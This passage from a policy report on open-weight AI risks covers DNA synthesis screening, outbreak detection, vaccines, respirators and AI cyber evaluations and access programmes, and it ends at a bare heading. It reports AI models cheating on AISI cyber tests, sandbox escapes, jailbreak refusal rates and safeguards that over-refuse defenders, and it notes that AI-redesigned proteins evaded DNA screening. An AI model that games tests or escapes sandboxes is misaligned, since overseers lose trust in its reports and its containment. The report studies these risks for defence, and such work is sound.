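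Open models also answer questions that closed models refuse. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a research blog post, describes an informal test with a legitimate question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both answered, and an expert gave each of them 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. The test used one question and one judge, so it is weak evidence of which model is best at biology. It does show that the permissiveness that gives open models low marks on *BioTIER* can also help researchers with legitimate questions.

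Safeguards on closed models can also block defenders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, their safeguards misclassified the work as hacking and blocked it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. Several signatories sell the chips or cloud services that run open-weight models.

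Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, calls this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Vetted access to closed models would also have helped Hugging Face if the company had arranged it before the attack.

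Some people who expect open models to cause many deaths still hesitate to oppose them. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and gives a very uncertain estimate that releasing them might cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. It still judges the benefits larger, because open models may reduce later and greater dangers, above all that people lose control of AI systems. It does not recommend release, however, because so many deaths would be a grave harm to accept for an uncertain benefit. Neither the estimate of deaths nor the judgment about benefits is based on measurement, and a reader who accepts the estimate but doubts that openness reduces the later dangers would conclude that the harms are larger.

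### What a release adds

Many arguments about open models rest on marginal risk, which is the extra risk a release creates beyond what attackers can already do with other models and sources. If a new model is no more useful to an attacker than one already available for download, withholding it protects nobody. Measuring risk this way prevents critics from blaming a release for dangers that existed before it, and helps regulators concentrate on the few models that add to what attackers can already do.

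OpenAI applied this test to its gpt-oss models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), which estimated how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make them. Even in this worst case, the models scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capability. On biological tests they scored about the same as the best existing open-weight models or slightly above, and OpenAI released them.

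The comparison with other open-weight models is more informative than the one with o3. Users of o3 faced refusals, monitoring and the loss of their accounts, so a slightly less capable downloadable model could still give an attacker more usable help. A marginal-risk test therefore needs to compare what attackers can actually obtain, including what they can get from a closed model despite its safeguards.

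Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the comparison is a "moving target" and that the company judges it by its own rules without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable evaluations. Each release also raises the baseline for the next. Epoch's scores for five open-weight models show how this can happen.

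| Model | Released | Score | Epoch's uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Each model in the table scored within the uncertainty range of the one before it, so each developer could have argued that its release added nothing clearly measurable. But the score rose by 9.4 points from the first model to the last, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the first and last models' ranges do not overlap. The index measures general ability, so these figures do not show that biological risk rose with it, but dangerous ability could also grow through a series of small increases that each pass the test.

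Comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date would show how much has changed since then. A developer could also set an absolute limit and refuse to publish any model above it, whatever its rivals had released. The limit would be most useful if the first developer to reach it held back. Once another company has released a model above the limit, attackers have the ability, and a developer that still holds back loses customers without making anyone much safer.

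## Defences against biological attack outside the model

Someone who has learned all they can from an unguarded model still has to obtain genetic material, build a weapon, release it, and hope that health authorities react too slowly. Defences at these later steps work the same way whether the attacker used a guarded chatbot, a stolen model or a library. A DNA supplier can refuse an order without knowing who advised the customer, and a good mask filters out a virus designed with AI just as well as a natural one. Most of these defences also help against laboratory accidents and natural epidemics.

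### How a supplier checks an order

Laboratories routinely buy DNA online from suppliers that build it to the sequence the customer sends. In synthesis screening, suppliers of DNA and RNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that the technology was dual use. By the mid-2000s private firms had written screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

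Screening software compares a DNA order with databases of known organisms, one stretch at a time. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers under the 2024 US framework examined stretches of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. If the best match for a stretch came from a regulated pathogen or toxin, the supplier treated it as a "sequence of concern", unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence. That exception prevents many false alarms, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives.

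Screening a DNA order by its best match alone can miss a worrying second match. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* contrasts this method with that of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body founded in 2009, whose members had a person assess the full list of matches. Human review catches more but takes staff time, which is a problem for a supplier that competes on price.

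Lists of regulated organisms also miss some dangerous sequences, because a sequence can be dangerous without belonging to any organism on the list. US guidance in the Federal Register (2023) therefore called for suppliers to also consider whether a sequence could contribute to disease or harm if someone put it into a different organism. This test is better but harder to apply, because biologists often don't know what a sequence does.

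The second check concerns the customer. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a match does not automatically mean a refusal. The supplier asks who the customer is, where they work and what the material is for. Federal guidance summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* extends this check to resellers and the final user, and asks everyone in the chain to keep records when sequences of concern change hands. (ASPR is the US health department's office for emergency preparedness.)

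A supplier can in some ways judge a suspicious customer better than a chatbot's developer can. It has a delivery address and payment details, and it can spend several days checking a doubtful order, whereas a chatbot's user expects an answer in seconds. It can also call the institute where the customer claims to work. This makes false alarms easier to resolve, although a front company with a plausible laboratory may still pass these checks.

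### Who screens and what they miss

Many American DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but some do not, and neither do many suppliers abroad, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The Center describes the cost of screening as modest, but a supplier that skips it can still charge less than one that screens, and customers who only want cheap DNA have no reason to prefer the more careful supplier.

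*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 proposed by Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. More than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesis machines would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers would identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and nine in ten of these catch a particular dangerous order, a supplier chosen at random would stop that order 72% of the time.

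An attacker who knew which companies did not screen could order from one of them, however many others did. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. If an attacker has to guess, and half of all refusals lead to an arrest, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a 44% chance of eventual success. If nobody follows up refusals, the attacker can keep trying until an order goes through, so screening is much more effective when suppliers report the orders they refuse.

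Even a careful supplier sees only its own orders, so it may not recognise a dangerous sequence that a customer has split among several companies. To detect this, suppliers would have to share information about suspicious orders without revealing their customers' commercial secrets.

Benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make DNA in-house, so no supplier sees the sequence. The manufacturer can build screening into the machine and check who buys it. These measures do not cover machines that laboratories already own.

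Newly designed sequences are another difficulty, because software that searches for resemblance to known threats may not recognise them. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that a study published in *Science* in October 2025 found in computer tests that some protein sequences redesigned with AI could evade the screening software. Screening companies had shipped fixes before the paper appeared, and the researchers had not shown that the designs would be dangerous. The quick response was encouraging, but the fixes protected only the customers of suppliers that installed them. Design tools will keep improving, so somebody has to pay for repeated testing and updates.

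Screening also cannot stop an attacker who does not need synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, points out that there are many other ways to alter DNA. An attacker could also bypass the supplier by collecting a natural sample or stealing one from a laboratory. Border controls could catch some of this material. However, American border agents can seize suspect samples but lack standard protocols for identifying them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

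Screening DNA orders is probably most effective against lone attackers, who depend on commercial suppliers and have trouble posing as a legitimate laboratory. It is less effective against a group with a convincing front company, and least effective against a state that can make its own DNA.

### The campaign for a legal duty

On 3 June 2026 scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking American lawmakers to make nucleic acid synthesis screening mandatory. Semafor reported that three rival chief executives had joined the call: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the full text carried by GEN, calls the evidence on present danger "genuinely mixed". It argues for mandatory screening because AI is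 improving quickly and because the supply chain has a weakness that scientists recognised more than two decades ago.

The letter calls for record-keeping as well as screening. If suppliers keep records of the sequences they sell, investigators can trace an attack to its source even when no single order looked suspicious at the time. The letter adds that knowing an attack can be traced deters misuse. The letter is not binding, even on the companies whose heads support it.

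The AI executives were asking for regulation of another industry, but several firms in that industry want it too. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the supporters of a bill that would require screening. A supplier that already pays for screening gains if the law makes its competitors pay as well. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts this industry support among the reasons for the policy's political momentum, but also warns of regulatory capture, in which the regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves.

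Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 29 January 2026. The bill would cover anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone who sells synthesis machines there. Foreign companies selling to American customers would be included, whether or not the customer had federal money. The Secretary of Commerce would have a year from enactment to issue the regulations and would have to review them at least every two years.

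These regulations would require suppliers to screen sequences and verify customers. They would also set up a way for suppliers to report suspicious orders, so that somebody could recognise an order split among several suppliers. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals by posing as attackers. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to correct the problem and could then lose its approved status. A court could also order damages of up to $500,000 from an individual or $750,000 from a company. For a large supplier, losing approved status might cost more than the damages, because recipients of federal funds could no longer buy from it.

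The bill covers companies that resell machines, but its definition does not clearly cover companies that resell DNA made by others. It would also not cover an American supplier that sold only to foreign customers. The June letter stresses records, but the bill as introduced does not expressly require suppliers to keep them, which would make audits difficult.

Congress had not passed the bill by 12 November. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* shows that a House bill on the same subject, introduced on 31 August, had gone to committee. A more modest measure, H.R. 3029, went from the House to the Senate on 21 July, according to BillTrack50. It supports voluntary standards "without regulation", in the words of the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and would have to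 be reintroduced.

### The American rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), which works through research funding and so did not need a new law. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

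NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what a supplier must do to be certified: screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop DNA synthesisers must not run a job unless a verified screening system has authorised it, although the policy allows limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. NIST will also test suppliers and their software by simulating attacks.

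ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes an earlier, similar funding condition. That framework, which an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace, relied heavily on suppliers to declare their own compliance. Under the new policy, outsiders verify it. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

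| Measure | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, June 2026 | Nobody | Asks Congress to act in its current session |
| Senate bill S. 3741 | Sellers of synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the US | Regulations due within a year of enactment; not enacted by 12 November 2026 |
| NSTM-6 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business | In stages from 5 November 2026; fully in October 2027 |
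| House bill H.R. 3029 | Nobody; supports voluntary standards | Not enacted by 12 November 2026 |

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a lone attacker who pays for DNA out of savings is free to use an uncertified supplier. The policy could still protect against such a person if certified suppliers found it simplest to screen everyone, which it encourages them to do. NTI notes that nothing requires this, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost.

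Specialists gave the policy a cautious welcome. 王方 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford as calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder, but criticised its exemption for orders below 50 nucleotides and its limit to federally funded researchers. Gronvall was concerned about benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange them.

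How well the policy works may depend on funding. NIST has to write standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, verify software and test suppliers, all within months. The policy makes these duties subject to available funding, and Endy doubts the money is assured. If NIST falls behind, it could delay certification or approve suppliers after superficial tests.

The certified list also makes it harder to keep attackers unsure about which suppliers screen orders. Researchers have to know which suppliers they may use, and anyone who sees the list can work out which companies are missing. The list is an imperfect guide for an attacker, because some of the missing companies will still screen their orders. A rule covering every supplier would remove the problem within the United States.

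No American rule can directly bind a foreign supplier that avoids the American market. Hopkins describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that more foreign suppliers could adopt screening without a treaty in order to sell to American customers. This is plausible for large exporters, which gain little from keeping two sets of procedures. The incentive is much weaker for a small company that sells only at home.

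### Detecting an outbreak

If an attacker releases a contagious agent, the damage depends greatly on how soon somebody notices. Usually a doctor sees an odd case, or several hospitals report the same symptoms, and a laboratory then identifies the cause. This can take weeks if the early symptoms look like flu. HIV spread for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981.

Wastewater monitoring can give an earlier warning. Infected people shed traces of many pathogens into the sewers, sometimes before they feel ill, and one sample can cover a whole district. Standard tests find only the organisms a laboratory has decided to look for. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample. Software then looks for sequences that resemble known pathogens, or for unfamiliar ones that become more common from week to week, so the method could detect a new pathogen.

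An epidemic that doubles every four days grows about elevenfold in two weeks. If the authorities would normally notice it at 10,000 infections, a system that gave two weeks' more warning would detect it at about 900. Contact tracers might cope with 900 people, and hospitals elsewhere would have time to prepare. Early warning also helps when an agent does not spread from person to person, because some treatments work best before symptoms start. After the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States, 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, according to the Hindustan Times article on India.

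Wastewater monitoring would also produce false alarms. If 500 sites each ran one test a day and 0.1% of the tests gave a false alarm, there would be about 180 a year. That is tolerable if each alarm leads to a second test, but not if each one closes a city. Wastewater monitoring also cannot identify who is infected, and it offers little warning of a toxin or a chemical weapon, because neither multiplies in its victims.

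The United States has only parts of such a system. In August 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a plan for national biodefence. It recommends a nationwide monitoring system that combines wastewater testing with metagenomic sequencing, and a law setting the system's coverage and how quickly it must detect a threat. The plan would also bring sequencing companies and other laboratories into a permanent network and require them to use compatible data standards. This matters because a county cannot recognise an unusual result as part of a national pattern without seeing its neighbours' results.

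Another proposal is a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund, which would pay for monitoring over several years and automatically release extra money in an emergency. Governments tend to spend heavily during an epidemic and then lose interest, so laboratories close and trained staff leave. A determined legislature could still cut the fund's money, but a year without an outbreak would no longer be enough to end the programme.

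### Finding who was responsible

Once doctors recognise an unusual outbreak, investigators have to establish whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate. If it was deliberate, they also have to find the culprit, which is called attribution. Geneticists compare the agent with known strains and look for signs of engineering, while police and intelligence officers examine purchases, travel, communications and laboratory records. Stored DNA orders can link a sequence to a customer, and an AI company's records may show who asked for relevant help. If the culprit ran an open-weight model privately, no AI company has such records, so investigators have to rely more on evidence from outside the model.

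Finding the source of an outbreak can be slow. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet government's secrecy delayed an answer for years. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found a line downwind of a military plant, which pointed to an accidental release from a weapons programme.

The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and infected 17 others. The American authorities had samples and a domestic crime scene, and the FBI ran one of the largest investigations in its history, yet they did not close the case until 2010. They concluded that an army scientist had acted alone, but he had died before any trial. A scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence by itself could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

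Attribution methods have improved since then, though not enough. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a policy group, still considers the United States not fully ready to determine who carried out the next biological attack. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarises the commission's view that AI could help design biological agents that existing methods cannot trace, but could also help investigators keep up. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to make FELIX, a US intelligence research programme on detecting signs of genetic engineering, a permanent service.

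Signs of engineering in a pathogen would not identify who made it, because many laboratories use the same methods. A natural pathogen used in an attack may show no such signs. Knowing early that an outbreak was deliberate would still be useful even if the attacker is unknown, because police could look for remaining material and hospitals could prepare for a second release. Good attribution also reduces the danger that a government will retaliate against an uninvolved country.

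### Deterring states and others

Attribution may prevent an attack if a potential attacker expects to be identified and punished. Resilience, which means the ability to limit harm and recover quickly, can also deter by making the attack less likely to achieve its purpose. A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Let B be the value that an attacker places on success and r the chance of success. Let C be the cost of punishment to the attacker and q the chance of being identified. An attacker who weighs gains against losses will go ahead only if

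r × B > q × C

Suppose a government values a successful attack at 100 and counts retaliation as a loss of 1,000. If the attack has a 50% chance of success, the expected gain is 50. With a 1% chance of being identified, the expected loss is 10, so the attack looks worthwhile. If better attribution raises that chance to 10%, the expected loss becomes 100 and the attack no longer makes sense. Resilience could have the same effect. If it lowered the chance of success to 5%, the expected gain would be 5, and even a 1% chance of being identified, with its expected loss of 10, would deter the attack.

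The comparison shows what deterrence needs, although nobody can put real numbers on a government's motives. States have territory, leaders and economies that others can threaten, so C can be very large. They may also want something specific from an attack, such as a military advantage, which a well-prepared opponent can deny them. Deterrence is weaker if leaders believe they can pass an attack off as a natural outbreak, as Soviet officials tried to do with an accident, or if they doubt that anyone would dare to retaliate.

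A better chance of attribution does not deter someone who is indifferent to being caught. Some attackers want to be known or expect to die, and may even regard identification as a reward. Investigators can still use attribution after an attack to find accomplices and prevent a second one.

Resilience may do a little to deter an attacker. Someone who hopes to bring down a society may give up if the most likely result is a brief outbreak, but someone satisfied with a few dozen deaths probably will not. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recognise the limits of traditional deterrence when dangerous abilities spread beyond states. Their approach combines prevention, detection, attribution and response, so that resilience reduces the damage even when it fails to discourage the attacker. Reducing damage is the more dependable benefit because it does not require guessing what the attacker wants.

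### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines train the immune system before infection, while drugs and antibodies treat people already infected or exposed. Governments can stockpile these products against known threats such as smallpox and anthrax. A new pathogen requires a new product, which researchers have to design, test, manufacture and distribute while people are falling ill.

Britain authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines, has since promoted a target of 100 days. Suppose there are 100 new infections when work on a vaccine begins, and each infected person infects two others over five days. After 100 days, or 20 rounds of infection, there would be about 100 million new infections per round if nothing slowed the spread. If other measures held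 the average to 1.2 others, there would be about 3,800. Other measures would therefore have to slow the epidemic even if a vaccine were ready in 100 days.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call for a "warm start", with factories, clinical trials and decision-making procedures ready before the emergency. They also point to China's growing dominance in drug ingredients. A country without access to those ingredients would have to wait to make a drug, even if it had an excellent design. Gronvall also would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

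Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab could speed up the design of vaccines and treatments. Its £100 million in funding, about £1.45 per resident, has to cover both medical research and work on preventing misuse. Faster research would not by itself provide factory space, trial volunteers or nurses to give injections.

Esvelt argues that vaccines would fail against an adversary who could release many variants, because developers would have to identify each one, make a vaccine for it and get it to the people who needed it. If a country's factories needed four months to make enough doses against one pathogen, ten pathogens that each required a separate vaccine would take 40 months, and the attacker could release more variants in that time.

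Esvelt assumes that the attacker can make many working agents, but the novices in the laboratory trial struggled to make even one harmless virus. A vaccine may also protect against several related variants, and updating an existing vaccine is usually quicker than inventing a new one. The argument is therefore most convincing when the attacker is a state or a large group with good laboratories. It would apply more widely if biological design tools improved and laboratory automation became cheap. Vaccines would still be useful against a single agent, which is all that most attackers could hope to produce.

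### Masks and cleaner air

Defences that work regardless of the pathogen do not have to be redeveloped for each new one. A respirator, for example, filters out airborne particles whichever virus or bacterium they carry. N95 respirators must remove at least 95% of test particles, but how well they protect people in use depends on how well they fit and whether people keep them on. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters can last through a long epidemic, which reduces dependence on factories that everyone else is also ordering from.

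The first need is to protect people who cannot stay at home, such as nurses, power station operators and food distributors. If enough of them stay at work, a society can survive even a severe epidemic while scientists look for a treatment. Reusable respirators for 20 million workers would cost $600 million, assuming $30 each and excluding storage, fitting and spare filters. The devices already exist, so most of the remaining work is buying and distributing them and training workers to use them. The training has to happen before an attack, because respirators are of little use to workers who have never handled one.

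Cleaner indoor air protects people who are not wearing protective equipment. Ventilation replaces contaminated air, filters remove particles, and ultraviolet lamps can inactivate microbes. If a source releases infectious particles at a constant rate, their eventual concentration in a well-mixed room is inversely proportional to the removal rate. For example, if ventilation provides two air changes an hour, adding filters equivalent to four more reduces the concentration to 2/(2 + 4), or one-third, of its previous level.

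Suppose also that each infected person would infect three others on average, and that half of these infections happen in rooms where the air can be cleaned in this way. If infections fall in proportion to the concentration, the average drops from three to two. If respirators then prevent 60% of the remaining infections, it drops to 0.8, and the epidemic shrinks. Neither measure would have been enough alone. Both work without anyone knowing which variant is spreading. The benefit would be smaller if people took off their respirators to eat together or caught the disease from their families at home.

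Portable filters and better ventilation are available now, but few buildings have enough of them to cope with a severe airborne epidemic. Ultraviolet lamps in the upper part of a room have long been used to control tuberculosis. Newer lamps use far-UVC, a shorter wavelength that penetrates skin and eyes much less, so they can shine on occupied spaces. Researchers still need better evidence on long-term exposure and on the ozone that some of these lamps produce. Equipping schools, hospitals and public transport would take years, so it is worth starting before an epidemic, especially since cleaner air would also reduce ordinary respiratory infections.

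These physical measures are the best answer to Esvelt's problem of many variants, but only for agents that travel through the air. They do little against contaminated food, diseases carried by insects, or attacks on crops and livestock. A release outdoors or in a crowded station could also expose many people before anyone knew to wear a mask.

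## Defences against AI-assisted cyberattack

Computing has no close equivalent of a DNA supplier that can refuse an order or a respirator that filters out any airborne germ. A network attacker needs no material that a supplier could check, and nothing short of unplugging a computer protects it from every kind of intrusion. But defenders can repair software in a way that nobody can repair the weaknesses in a human body that a virus exploits. A programmer can correct a flaw once and send the correction to every copy in the world.

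Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, so a safeguard that stops a model from searching for them hinders both. A defender gains more from a thorough search. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its maker repairs 90. An attacker who finds five of the 100 at random still has about a 42% chance of finding at least one that is unrepaired. If the maker repairs 99, the chance falls to 5%. The defender's odds are probably better when both sides use similar models, which are likely to find many of the same flaws. But the defender has to search first and get the repairs installed.

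### Attacks on simulated networks

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with weaknesses built in. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

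AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a later version of the same model finished in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, two equally able models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement, because the first version never completed it and the later one did so in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

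In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the same test on Kimi K3. The table combines their results, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with AISI's earlier ones.

| Model on The Last Ones | Full completions | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
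| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable American models, July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

AISI had published no newer result of this kind by late November. In July it reported that it had found models cheating in all its tests of cyber capability, which is another reason to treat the scores as approximate.

The ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The attacker starts with access to the network, and a route to the end is certain to exist. Nobody monitors the network, no defensive software is running, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside.

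The earlier formula for repeated attempts gives some idea of how much a watchful defender would reduce an attacker's chances. If defenders had a 50% chance of catching and shutting out the attacker after each failure, a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts, as Kimi K3 did, would eventually get through 18% of the time. One that succeeds in 60% of attempts would get through 75% of the time. Real defences would also lower the success rate of each attempt, by an amount that these tests do not measure. However, an attacker shut out of one company can try another, and attackers are often in countries whose police will not act against them.

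Evidence on whether AI can breach well-defended targets is mixed. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular, an outside evaluator, judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". Either way, organisations with ordinary or poor security are at greater risk than those with the best security.

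### Who gets the strongest models first

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used managed access to give defenders a lead. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and in April gave it to about 50 partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among them. The partners received the stronger version of the model, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

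In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first group had largely lacked. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. A separate verification programme lets approved security professionals use other Claude models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic has kept improving its restricted models. It says that Mythos 5.2, released in November, finds flaws better than its predecessor (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

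OpenAI released Astra to the public but restricted its advanced cyber abilities. Under its September plan, a small group of testers would get access to them first, followed by vetted defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. The public version's safeguards are meant to stop users from exploiting unknown flaws in critical systems or carrying out a complete attack on a hardened target. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

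By the end of November, OpenAI had settled on stricter terms for Astra than the September plan suggested. Daybreak Blue membership alone no longer unlocks the model's advanced abilities.

| Access | Who can get it | Intended work | Safeguards on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user of the model | Reviewing and repairing code, planning against threats | Standard |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, companies and governments | Analysing malicious software, responding to incidents, checking repairs | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red approval |
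| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses only | Authorised mock attacks and research into flaws | Fewer refusals |

Members may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. The standard safeguards apply until a member switches to the relaxed ones, which limits what someone who steals an ordinary employee's account can do.

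These restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from leading models, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

The first Glasswing partners found flaws far faster than before. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

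Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws it rated severe. Reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were as severe as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%.

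Anthropic said the figure was low partly because maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, and because some fix flaws without announcing it. But it also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers. A severe flaw took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

The backlog has since grown. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings of all severities, with 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public record. Since September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

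*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also reports the figure of 217, which is not the programme's total, since Mozilla alone repaired more than that. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, 15 recorded fixes in about two months is very few, and the undercounting would have to be enormous to account for such a low number.

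Firms that fix their own code do much better. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product fixed more than 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model. They had staff and could change the code without persuading anyone outside the firm. Funding open-source maintainers might therefore improve security more at present than a model that finds more flaws. Anthropic has begun to support a project that helps maintainers sort through reports. Many partners already use Mythos Preview to write fixes, although somebody still has to check that a fix doesn't break anything.

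### Slow repairs and a short lead

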